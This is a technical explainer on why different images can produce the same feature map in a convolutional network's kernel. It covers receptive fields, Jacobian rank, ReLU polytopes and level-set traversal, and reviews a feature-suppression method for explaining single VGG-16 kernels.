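# Why different images produce the same kernel activation, and how to tell what caused it

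## Kernels, feature maps and the question of what activated them

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition program that computes its answer in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Most of its computation consists of applying kernels, which are small grids of numbers, called weights, learned from example images. The network applies each kernel at every position of a layer's input and collects the results in a second grid, the kernel's feature map. High values in the map mark the places where the input fits the kernel's weights well. Researchers use these maps to work out what a kernel responds to, but two images that look clearly different can give one kernel nearly the same feature map. Each is then a matching image for the other. Because such images exist, and a computer can generate them on demand, it is hard to tell which content of a photograph activated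 the kernel.

### From pixels to a feature map

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes convolution as a sliding operation. The kernel lies over one patch of the input, each weight multiplies the value beneath it, and the sum of the products becomes one value of the feature map. The kernel then moves along and repeats this with the same weights. For example, a 3×3 kernel might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch of a grey image whose three columns have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the sum is 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.2. The sum is 0 on a uniform patch and negative where the image gets darker from left to right. This kernel's map is therefore high along vertical edges that are brighter on the right.

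A colour image consists of three input grids (red, green and blue), and a layer deep in the network takes in hundreds, one for each kernel of the layer before. A kernel has a separate small grid of weights for each of them, and the network adds the results, position by position, into a single output map. It usually adds a constant too, the bias *b*. Write *x<sub>c</sub>* for input map *c* and *w<sub>c</sub>* for the kernel's weights on that map. The value at position (*u*, *v*) is then

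$$F(u,v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_c(i,j)\,x_c(u+i,\,v+j)\Big)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. With no bias, the edge kernel above gives zero after ReLU wherever the bright side is on the left, as it does on a blank wall.

The size of the map depends on the stride, the step the kernel takes between positions, and on the padding, a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width *i*, a kernel of width *k*, padding *p* and stride *s*, the map has width ⌊(*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s*⌋ + 1. For example, a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and padding 1 turns a 5×5 input into a 3×3 map. Pooling layers shrink maps further by replacing each small block of values with one number, usually the maximum. This maximum stays the same when a peak moves within its block, so pooling helps a network tolerate small shifts of the image.

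### How depth widens the view

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the part of the image that can affect its value. For a 3×3 kernel in the first layer this is a square of 3×3 pixels. A 3×3 kernel in the second layer covers nine positions of the first layer's maps, whose own squares overlap, so its receptive field is 5×5; a third such layer brings it to 7×7. Strides and pooling speed up the growth, because after them neighbouring positions lie further apart in the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

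$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here *k<sub>l</sub>* is the width of the kernel or pooling window in layer *l*, and the product runs over the strides of all earlier layers.

Two networks recur in most of the experiments on this subject. VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, is a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels, five max-pooling layers and three final layers that turn the result into scores for 1,000 classes of object. ResNet-50, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, has 50 layers, arranged in blocks with shortcut connections that add each block's input to its output. The standard versions of both learned from ImageNet, a collection of well over a million labelled photographs. For VGG-16 and its usual 224×224-pixel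 input, the formula gives these values at the last convolutional layer of each block:

| VGG-16 block | Kernels in the layer | Size of each map | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 224×224 | 5×5 |
| 2 | 128 | 112×112 | 14×14 |
| 3 | 256 | 56×56 | 40×40 |
| 4 | 512 | 28×28 | 92×92 |
| 5 | 512 | 14×14 | 196×196 |

The last pooling layer brings the figure to 212. For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues calculated 483, more than twice the width of the image, so every pixel can affect every position of the final maps. Pixels near the centre have more influence, though, because they reach the unit by more routes. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the area with real influence is a fraction of the theoretical one, and that influence fades from the centre roughly like a bell curve. A high value deep in a network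 therefore points to a region of the image without a sharp boundary.

### Changing the image while the weights stay fixed

Training adjusts weights. A procedure called back-propagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. The same calculation can run on down to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses it this way: the weights stay as training left them and the image changes. One starts with some image *x*, which may be noise, a blank or a photograph, and runs it through the network. A loss *L* then scores the response with a single number, lower when the response is closer to what one wants. Back-propagation gives the derivative of *L* for each pixel, and the pixels move a small step against it:

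$$x \leftarrow x-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times is gradient descent on the image.

Everything then depends on the loss. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the best-known choice, activation maximisation, which makes a response as large as possible. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the goal as *x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*), where *a* is the activation of the chosen unit. The other choice is to keep the response as it was for a given image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, fit both into one scheme in which only the loss differs. With Φ(*x*) for the response to the changing image and Φ<sub>0</sub> for the response to the reference image,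 the two losses are

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{max}}=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\Phi_i(x)$$

where Φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the component to maximise and *Z* a scaling constant. The keeping loss reaches zero when the responses agree and rises again if the response becomes too weak or too strong. The maximising loss goes on falling for as long as the response grows. Mahendran and Vedaldi also allow a mask that limits the comparison to chosen components. If the mask leaves only one kernel's map, minimising the first loss becomes a search for a matching image.

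An image that maximises a response can include features that aren't necessary for the response. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, whose maximised image had eyes and downward-curving edges. This suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A search for several different maximised images found some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon, which was close enough to dog fur in colour and texture. A maximised image is not well suited to showing what in the spoon photograph activated the unit, because it may produce a far stronger response than the spoon did.

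Without constraints, the optimiser in both kinds of search tends to fill the image with fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalise large pixel values or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, jitter the image between steps, or generate the candidate images with a second network trained on natural images. These constraints also affect the result, so an optimised image may look smooth or natural more because of them than because of the kernel.

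### An orange, striped, round object

Suppose a photograph shows an orange ball with dark stripes on a pale table, and a kernel in the fourth block of VGG-16 has a 28×28 map that is close to zero except for one patch of high values. When the map is enlarged eight times to match the photograph, the patch covers the ball. This shows where the kernel responded, to within the width of its receptive field, but not whether the colour, the stripes or the round shape caused the response. The orange and the stripes occupy the same pixels, and with a receptive field of 92 pixels, even a kernel that responds to curved outlines can be active over the middle of the ball. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021) posed this problem for single kernels in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*. Heatmap methods score pixels or regions by their contribution, which is a more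 careful approach than enlarging the map, but they still show only locations.

Current work still infers which feature activated a neuron from where in the image it was active. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, a model that takes both images and text, for this step. The model receives a composite picture with heatmap regions for one neuron and a prompt asking which visual feature, such as a texture, shape or colour, those regions share. It outputs a judgement on whether a single feature explains the activity, and a short description. Using several images helps rule out some features. If the kernel is also active over a tiger, for example, roundness is a less likely explanation. But if every example is both orange and striped, either word fits all of them equally well.

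Telling which feature caused the activation requires an image that has one feature without the other. If a grey ball with the same stripes gives the same map, the orange colour made no difference to this response. A person can make a few such images by hand, but only for features they have already thought of. Gradient descent can find changes nobody thought of by minimising a loss that keeps the map the same while pushing the image away from the original photograph.

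### Robustness, invariance and adversarial sensitivity

Descriptions of how a response behaves when the image changes often confuse robustness with invariance. An activation is robust to a particular change in one image if its map changes by less than a tolerance the researcher has set. A kernel is invariant to a named kind of change, such as a small shift or a change of colour, if its response stays the same under that change across images. If the striped ball turns grey and the map stays within the tolerance, the activation is robust to that recolouring, but a claim that the kernel is invariant to colour needs the same result on many other pictures. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition, under which a network is invariant to any alteration Δ*x* that leaves its output exactly equal, whether or not the alteration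 has a name. This definition suits the mathematics, but an explanation for a human reader still has to name the change.

Adversarial sensitivity means that a tiny change in the image, often one that people can hardly see, alters the response greatly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, define it for a single unit with response *r* as

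$$s(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\,|r(x)-r(x+\delta)|$$

which is the largest movement that any perturbation *δ* of length below *ε* can cause. They average this over many images and divide by the unit's standard deviation across unaltered images. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the units just before the class scores moved on average by more than ten times that standard deviation. Each of these units is the average of one final feature map, so the maps must have moved as well. ResNet-50 copies with adversarial training, which includes such perturbed images in the training data, were much less sensitive.

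*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) distinguishes sensitivity adversarial examples from invariance adversarial examples. In an invariance adversarial example, the image changes enough for a person to label it differently, but the classifier's decision stays the same. This makes it related to the matching image.

One kernel can show all of these properties at once, and the edge kernel from the start of the section helps explain why. Brightening all nine pixels of the patch by 0.3 leaves the sum at 1.2. The same brightening leaves the sum unchanged for any other patch, so the kernel is invariant to uniform brightening. Darkening the left column by 0.1 and brightening the right column by 0.1 raises the sum by half, to 1.8, even though the uniform brightening is nearly four times as large a change, measured as the straight-line distance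 between the two sets of pixel values. The effect of a change depends on its direction, and a deep network can be very sensitive to changes in some directions.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tested 77 class-score units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Using the image that excited each unit most as the reference, they searched for distant images that kept the response and close ones that destroyed it. The distant images were 271 away on average, on a scale where turning one black pixel white counts as 1.73, and lowered the response by 34%. The close ones were only 72 away and lowered it by 111%, to below zero. The distant images were therefore almost four times as far away but lowered the response by about a third as much. A strict definition of "the same response" would still exclude many of them. The experiment also tried to preserve only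 a single value, which is less demanding than preserving every position of a kernel's map.

To explain a kernel's response to a photograph, one can first generate images that match the photograph's feature map within a stated tolerance. The next step is to make these images as different from one another as possible while preserving the match, because near-copies reveal little. One then determines whether their differences reflect an invariance of the kernel or only the penalties and starting image of the search. After that, one can attribute the activation to parts of the original photograph and test the explanation by predicting the kernel's response to images not used to develop it.

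## Why many different images give a kernel the same feature map

Different images can produce the same feature map because the map usually holds far fewer numbers than the image, and because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. Either reason is enough on its own, and both appear in a kernel small enough to work out by hand.

### A kernel that covers one pixel

Take a kernel that covers a single pixel of a colour image, with weights of −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue. It has no bias, and a ReLU follows. If each colour value lies between 0 and 1, the response is

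$$a(r,g,b)=\max(0,\;2g-r-b)$$

The dark green (0, 0.5, 0) gives 1.0. So do the light green (0.5, 1, 0.5), because 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the yellow (0.9, 1, 0.1), because 2 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 1. You can't tell from the response which of these colours the pixel had.

Two changes explain all of these matches. Adding grey means adding the same amount *s* to every channel, which changes the sum by 2*s* − *s* − *s* = 0. Trading red for blue means adding *t* to red and taking *t* from blue, and this changes the sum by −*t* + *t* = 0. One can combine the two freely, so the pixels with a response of 1.0 lie on a plane:

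$$(r,g,b)=(0,\,0.5,\,0)+s\,(1,1,1)+t\,(1,0,-1)$$

The light green has *s* = 0.5 and *t* = 0, and the yellow has *s* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.4. Only two independent directions leave the response unchanged, because colour space has three dimensions and a step along the weights themselves, (−1, 2, −1), changes the response.

The limits on pixel values restrict this plane to a triangle whose corners are the dark green, pure yellow (1, 1, 0) and cyan (0, 1, 1). For a response of 1.5, the triangle has a quarter of that area. For 2.0, the highest response the kernel can give, the triangle shrinks to one point, pure green.

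A zero response narrows down a pixel's colour much less than a positive response, which confines it to a flat slice of colour space. Every pixel with 2*g* no greater than *r* + *b* gives zero, including black, white, all greys, red, blue and the orange (1, 0.5, 0). Such pixels cover half of all possible colours, since replacing each value by one minus itself reverses the sign of 2*g* − *r* − *b*.

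If the kernel slides over a whole photograph, each pixel has its own slice or half of colour space in which the activation stays the same. You could therefore recolour every pixel separately, in thousands of different ways, without changing the feature map.

### Counting the free directions in VGG-16

Kernels deeper in a network have no such simple formula, but we can still count the directions in which a small change to the image leaves the feature map nearly unchanged. We do this with the Jacobian *J*, a table of derivatives with one row for each value in the feature map and one column for each value in the image. A small change *δ* to the image changes the map by approximately *Jδ*, so the direction of *δ* is locally free if *Jδ* = 0.

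The number of independent free directions is *n* − rank(*J*), where *n* is the number of values in the image and rank(*J*) is the number of linearly independent rows in *J*. A feature map with *m* values gives *J* *m* rows, so its rank is at most *m* and there are at least *n* − *m* free directions. For VGG-16, *n* is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

| End of VGG-16 block | Values in one map | Free directions, at least | Values in all maps of the layer |
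|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,176 | 100,352 | 3,211,264 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 137,984 | 1,605,632 |
| 3 | 3,136 | 147,392 | 802,816 |
| 4 | 784 | 149,744 | 401,408 |
| 5 | 196 | 150,332 | 100,352 |

Two thirds of all directions are therefore free for a map in block 1, and 99.9% are free for a map in block 5. In block 1, directions are free because the three colour values of each pixel become one map value, as with the toy kernel. On a grey image, a kernel that moves one pixel at a time produces as many map values as there are pixels. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) points out that the matrix of such a convolution usually has full rank, in which case no direction is free where the whole map is positive. The edge kernel is an exception because brightening the image uniformly doesn't change its map.

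The figures in the table are minimums for a map without zeros. Where the sum before ReLU is clearly negative, a small change in the image leaves the map value at zero, so the Jacobian row for that position contains only zeros. If the orange, striped ball activates a block 4 kernel at 60 of its 784 positions, at least 150,468 directions are free instead of 149,744.

Later layers can't undo this loss. *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) defines the rank of a network as the rank of its Jacobian and shows that it can only stay the same or fall with depth. This is because the chain rule makes the Jacobian a product of one matrix per layer, and a product never has a higher rank than any of its factors. The researchers also measured a decline from layer to layer in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used only the Jacobian's columns for a small patch,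 because a full Jacobian for ResNet-50 would have taken over 150 GB of graphics memory and several days for a single image.

A later paper, *Transforming Rank* (2026), notes that shortcut connections can prevent this decline, because a residual block whose added branch is small loses no rank. This matters for whole layers, but the minimum for one kernel still holds in a ResNet because it depends only on how many values the kernel's map has.

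*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into convex regions and applies a single affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) within each one. Max-pooling preserves this structure. Moving an image in a free direction therefore leaves the feature map exactly the same as long as the image stays in its region, so "locally" is not limited to very small steps.

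The matrix changes beyond the region's border, and so do the free directions. One can still reach distant matches by recalculating the directions along the way. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) calls a path that always follows the free directions a null curve, and all the inputs along it give the same output. Its sequel, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), extends the method to piecewise differentiable layers, including those with ReLU.

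### One unit, one map or a whole layer

How much an image can change depends heavily on which activations must stay the same. Holding a single unit fixed removes one direction of change and leaves at least 150,527. Most of these are trivial, because a unit in a block 3 map has a receptive field of 40×40 pixels, or 4,800 colour values, and the image's other 145,728 values can't affect it. An image could match on that unit and still show a different scene everywhere outside the square.

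Holding the whole feature map fixed removes most of the freedom to change pixels outside a receptive field, because the receptive fields together cover the image. Any change must then leave the kernel's output the same at every position. Such changes can still be large, because neighbouring positions constrain only certain combinations of pixel values.

Matching all the maps of a layer, as a model metamer does, is far stricter than matching one kernel's map, because an image can match one map closely and differ from the reference in all the others. In the first four blocks of VGG-16, the layer has more values than the image, so the counts alone don't guarantee any free directions. Some may still exist, because many of the layer's values are zero or depend on one another. In block 5, the layer has 100,352 values, which is 50,176 fewer than the image, so at least that many directions are free.

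To match, an image's feature map has to agree with the reference map at every position. If the striped ball moves 16 pixels to the right, the patch of high values moves two positions to the right, because neighbouring positions in a block 4 map are 8 pixels apart in the image. The new map then has zeros where the reference has high values, so the images no longer match, even though the kernel responds to the ball exactly as before.

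The zeros also rule out anything that would activate the kernel at those positions. Matching images therefore have activating content in roughly the same places, to within a receptive field, but that content can look different. The moved ball would count as a match if we compared only the highest value in each map, or the average. Anyone who calls two responses "the same" should specify which comparison they used.

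### Tolerances and pixel limits

In practice nobody demands exact equality. A tolerance adds images that change the map only slightly, and the singular values of the Jacobian determine how many. The singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions in image space and gives each a number *σ*, the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks a small step in that direction. A step of length *t* along direction *i* changes the map by *σ<sub>i</sub>t*. If the map may move by at most *ε*, the longest allowed step is

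$$t_i=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_i}$$

at least while the image stays in the same affine region. Free directions have *σ* = 0 and no limit. With *ε* = 1, a direction with *σ* = 5 allows a step of 0.2, and one with *σ* = 0.05 allows a step of 20. The longer step is enough to change every colour value in a VGG-16 input by about 5% of its range. For the toy kernel, a tolerance of 0.05 either way turns the triangle of matching colours into a slab about 0.04 thick.

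Matches within a tolerance can therefore exist even when no direction leaves the output unchanged. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) works through the case of a square matrix of full rank, for which different inputs always give different outputs. A large change to the input then alters the output least along the direction with the smallest singular value, while an adversarial perturbation follows the direction with the largest.

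Measurements suggest that trained networks have many directions of low sensitivity. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) computed the singular values for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs. The largest values grew over the first five layers, while the small ones fell considerably. The sixth layer, which shrinks the maps, had far fewer non-zero values.

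*Neural Expansion* (2026) reported that only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero in a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. The network's prediction also stayed the same over longer distances in directions with low singular values. These results are for the last layer before the class scores, and separating ten classes needs few directions. The Jacobian of a single early kernel may look quite different.

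Larger vision models vary more. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) found that the singular values of some encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, fell off rapidly, while those of Barlow Twins, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, stayed fairly even. In all 26 encoders they tested, the effective number of sensitive directions was lower after training than with random weights. They estimated the singular values from a limited number of random probes, so their figures are useful for comparing models but aren't counts of free directions.

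Pixel limits reduce the range of images that give the same feature map. A white pixel can't get brighter and a black one can't get darker, so in an overexposed photograph you can move along many free directions only one way. A step has to stop when the first pixel reaches the end of its range, even if the singular values allow a longer one. Deeper layers have a similar limit, because their inputs have usually passed through a ReLU and can't be negative. Carlsson's description of the inputs that produce a given layer output explicitly includes this condition.

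In the toy kernel, the triangle of matches shrinks to a point as the response approaches the maximum. An image optimised to activate a kernel as strongly as possible may likewise have few matches, even if ordinary photographs that activate the kernel moderately have many.

### Polytopes of matching inputs

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, worked out the shape of the set of matches for a whole layer with ReLU. Let *x* be the layer's input, with *d* values, and let row *w<sub>i</sub>* of the weight matrix and bias *b<sub>i</sub>* belong to unit *i*. A target input *x<sup>t</sup>* gives the sums *ỹ<sub>i</sub>* before ReLU. Another input *x* produces the same output if and only if

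$$w_i^{\top}x+b_i=\tilde y_i\quad\text{where }\tilde y_i>0,\qquad\qquad w_i^{\top}x+b_i\le 0\quad\text{where }\tilde y_i\le 0$$

Suppose *N*<sub>+</sub> of the sums are positive, with *N*<sub>+</sub> < *d*. By their proposition, the matching inputs then form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body that may extend to infinity, within a flat subspace of at least *d* − *N*<sub>+</sub> dimensions.

In the proof, each equation describes a hyperplane, which has one dimension less than the space around it, so *N*<sub>+</sub> of them intersect in a subspace of at least *d* − *N*<sub>+</sub> dimensions. Each inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane. Cutting the subspace with these half-spaces leaves a convex polytope of matches, or the whole subspace if none of them cuts into it. For the toy kernel, where *d* is 3, a positive response gives a plane and a zero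 gives a half-space, before the pixel limits apply.

The same reasoning applies to a single feature map if we keep only that kernel's rows. It also explains why more training data wouldn't get rid of the polytopes. Li and his co-authors argue that the polytopes come from the activation function, and that new weights would only change their shape and size.

Polytopes vary in how far they extend. Behrmann and colleagues trained a network with 3,500 first-layer units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Digits that activated at least 784 of those units had no other match. Below 723 active units, the set of matches was unbounded, ignoring the limits on pixel values, and in between both kinds occurred. In another network, whose first layer had only 100 units, they altered a 3 until it looked like a 6 or a 4 while all 100 values stayed the same.

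Li and colleagues searched over images to find the corners of a polytope. Their loss keeps the positive units at their target values, pushes one chosen inactive unit as far below zero as possible, and holds the other inactive units near zero. Choosing a different unit leads to a different corner. A loss that only compares values after ReLU wouldn't reach the corners, because its gradient vanishes once the image enters the polytope, so the search stops near the edge.

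They first tried this on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, using a 7 as the target. One search started from the 7 itself and another from a different digit, and each found five corners of a polytope. The corners were on average 1.33 apart in the first search and 1.28 in the second, about 13% of the average distance between two images in the dataset (10.21). They then mixed the five corners in random proportions to make 2,000 new images from each polytope. The network classified every one as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0, including those that looked nothing like a 7.

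For VGG-16, they matched fc6, the first layer after the convolutional blocks. The corners were 12–24% as far apart as two ImageNet images. In one example, the corners were 4,907 apart and the ImageNet images 37,538. The network again assigned all 2,000 mixtures to the target's class, with an average confidence between 0.963 and 0.996.

These percentages compare the corners with one another, not with the target. A polytope found by starting from an unrelated photograph lies near that photograph, so its images can look entirely different from the target while the corners look almost identical to each other. To get corners that differ visibly, the researchers restricted the search to blends of 37 million patches from real photographs. Starting from a photograph of a church, they found images that matched the features of a cleaver image and were 9,588 apart on average.

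The matches are approximate, however, and a shared class label is a loose test of whether features match. Identical features at fc6 would give identical confidence, but the blended church images scored 0.800 on average, while the cleaver scored 0.999. Some error is expected because the proposition applies to a layer's input, which is the image itself only in the first layer. At fc6, the polytope lies in a space of 25,088 activations, so a mixture of two matching images doesn't have to match.

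### Following a level set

For a single number, such as one unit's response or a class score, the same geometry has a simpler description. The level set of a function *g* at value *c* contains every input *x* with *g*(*x*) = *c*, like a contour line on a map. Let *γ*(*t*) be a smooth path within it. Since *g* stays constant along the path,

$$0=\frac{d}{dt}\,g(\gamma(t))=\nabla g(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)$$

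and every permitted step is perpendicular to the gradient. Where the gradient isn't zero, that leaves *n* − 1 directions. The toy kernel's gradient is (−1, 2, −1) wherever it responds, and its plane of matching colours is perpendicular to exactly this direction.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues used this to walk from one photograph towards another without losing the classifier's confidence in the original class. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, repeats these steps, starting with the current image *x* equal to the source photograph:

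1. Take the difference Δ*x* between the destination image and the current image *x*.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the classification loss for the source's class.
3. Remove the part of Δ*x* that lies along *g*, and move a fraction *η* of the remainder:

$$\Delta x_{\perp}=\eta\left(\Delta x-\frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

4. Add a small step against *g*, which raises the confidence again if the curve of the level set has lowered it.
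5. Stop if the confidence has dropped too far below that of the source.

On ImageNet they set *η* to 0.01, limited the correction to 0.002 per colour value, allowed a drop of 0.2 in confidence and ran 400 steps. If step 3 never removed anything, those 400 steps would close about 98% of the gap.

The final images came close to their destinations. In a test on an ordinary ResNet-50, with about 1,000 source photographs and five destinations of other classes for each, the difference averaged 0.008 per colour value (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). In one example, a photograph of a goose became an image that any person would call a Scottish terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. Confidence also remained high along the straight line between source and final image, averaging 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the sources.

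It is surprising that a straight line works, since it crosses many affine regions with different gradients. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that this is possible because a line through *k* regions has to be perpendicular to about *k* gradients, which leaves about *n* − *k* independent directions to choose from.

But they tested class confidence, not kernels. Confidence is one number, while a block 4 map has 784, so a kernel version of step 3 would have to remove up to 784 gradients. Confidence also levels off near 1, so the underlying scores can change a great deal while it moves only from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the algorithm also allows it to drop by 0.2. A kernel's activation has no such ceiling. The goose that looks like a terrier therefore doesn't show that one could turn any photograph into any other while keeping a feature map the same.

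### Whether the differences are visible

The traversal paper notes that the existence of level sets isn't very significant in itself. The same is true of the numbers in the table, because a dimension count gives the same weight to a faint speckle as to a change from orange to grey.

With 8 bits per colour value, an image for VGG-16 takes 1,204,224 bits, while one kernel's feature map in block 5, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes 6,272. So on average, at least 2<sup>1,197,952</sup> different images share each possible map exactly. But nearly all possible images are coloured static, so this count doesn't show whether any two recognisable photographs have the same map.

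Experiments support this. People could hardly tell apart the corners of the first VGG-16 polytopes, and visible differences appeared only after the search had to use patches of photographs. In Behrmann and colleagues' network with 3,500 units, the digits with a bounded set of matches could be changed only imperceptibly. Tausani and colleagues searched for distant images that preserved one unit's response. Maximising distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it in middle and late layers mainly changed texture and pose.

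Changing the striped ball from orange to grey moves the image in one direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. At least 149,744 independent directions leave the feature map of a kernel in block 4 unchanged, but we can't tell from this number whether the colour change is a combination of them. The kernel may well respond to orange and very little else.

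## Generating images that keep one kernel's feature map

One way to find out what a kernel responds to is to remove everything from a photograph that doesn't affect the kernel's map. Zhuang and colleagues do this by gradient descent, preserving the map of one chosen kernel while suppressing the maps of all other kernels in the same layer. They assume that content that doesn't affect the chosen kernel's map will activate some of the others. If a kernel responds only to the orange of the striped ball, for example, the stripes should fade, because removing them reduces the activation of the kernels that respond to stripes.

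### The procedure and its three losses

1. Choose a photograph *x*, a layer, and a kernel *i* that responds to the photograph.
2. Run the photograph through the network and record the kernel's map *F<sub>i</sub>*, along with the maps *F<sub>j</sub>* of the other kernels in the layer.
3. Change the pixels by gradient descent on a weighted sum of three losses.
4. Run the finished image *x̂* through the network and compare its maps with the recorded ones.
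5. Repeat this with other photographs and look for content that all the finished images share.

With *W* and *H* for the width and height of a map, and *W*<sub>0</sub> and *H*<sub>0</sub> for those of the image, the losses for preservation, suppression and regularisation are

$$L_p=\frac{\|\hat F_i-F_i\|_2}{WH\,\|F_i\|_2}\qquad L_s=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\|\hat F_j\|_1}{WH\sum_{j\ne i}\|F_j\|_1}\qquad L_r=\frac{\|\hat x\|_1}{W_0H_0}$$

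and the total is *L* = *L<sub>p</sub>* + *αL<sub>s</sub>* + *βL<sub>r</sub>*. Dividing by the size of the original maps makes the losses less dependent on how strongly a layer responds, so one learning rate can serve several layers.

The L1 norm, ‖·‖<sub>1</sub>, adds up absolute values, while the L2 norm, ‖·‖<sub>2</sub>, is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a new map is wrong by 4 at one position, or by 1 at each of four positions. The L1 norm of the error is 4 in both cases, but the L2 norm is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Zhuang and colleagues chose L2 for preservation because it is more sensitive to large errors. For suppression they chose L1, which lets the other maps keep a few high values where the chosen kernel's content also activates their kernels.

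The penalty on the image is meant to reduce noise. Several convolution layers filter out much of an image's fine noise, so many noisy images give almost the same map as a clean one. An L1 penalty tends to set many pixel values to zero and leave some others fairly large, which suits an image that should keep only a few features.

The experiments used VGG-16 and photographs from six classes. The learning rate started at 10 and was halved whenever the loss had not fallen for about 50 iterations, and every run converged within 10,000 iterations. Even at a rate of 10, *L<sub>r</sub>* with a weight of 1 moves each colour value by only 0.0002 per step, because it divides by the image's 50,176 pixels. The formula names its weights *α* and *β*, but the setup description lists *β* = 1.0 and *γ* = 1.0. These are presumably the same two weights, both set to 1.

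Weights of 1 seem unlikely to work with the formulas as printed. A map in block 4 has 784 values, so a blank image that gave zero in every map would have an *L<sub>p</sub>* of 1/784, or about 0.0013, and the other two losses would be zero. The original photograph has an *L<sub>p</sub>* of zero and an *L<sub>s</sub>* of 1/784, but its *L<sub>r</sub>* is about 1.2 if its colour values average 0.4. Its total loss would then be more than 900 times that of the blank image. The published images aren't blank, so the code may have scaled the losses differently, or the descent may have settled in a local minimum. Anyone who repeats the procedure will probably need to tune the weights.

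### How closely the maps matched

For the main test, Zhuang and colleagues drew four kernels at random from the last layer of each block, and 180 ImageNet training images for each kernel. They compared their method with three others that work backwards from an activation to the pixels. Deconvolution sends a signal back through the layers and drops its negative values at each ReLU. Guided backpropagation also drops the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative for the original image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the activation among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Each of these three methods produces a picture of pixel importance, which the researchers fed into the network as if it were a photograph.

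They measured preservation with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 when the chosen kernel's new map is identical to the original. They measured suppression with the mean squared error (MSE) between the other kernels' maps and a map of zeros, which is the average squared activation. Each cell gives the SSIM, then the MSE.

| VGG-16 block | Zhuang and colleagues | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
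|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 2.24 | 0.14 / 1.51 | 0.18 / 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.83 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 4.25 | 0.22 / 2.88 | 0.14 / 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.77 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 2.10 | 0.19 / 1.67 | 0.17 / 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.27 |

The optimised images preserved the chosen map best in every block. LRP suppressed the other kernels better in block 1 and about equally well in block 2, but a blank image would also suppress them, so a low MSE is only meaningful alongside a high SSIM. In blocks 4 and 5, the MSE averaged 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.46. Since an MSE can't be negative, a few images must have activated the other kernels far more than average.

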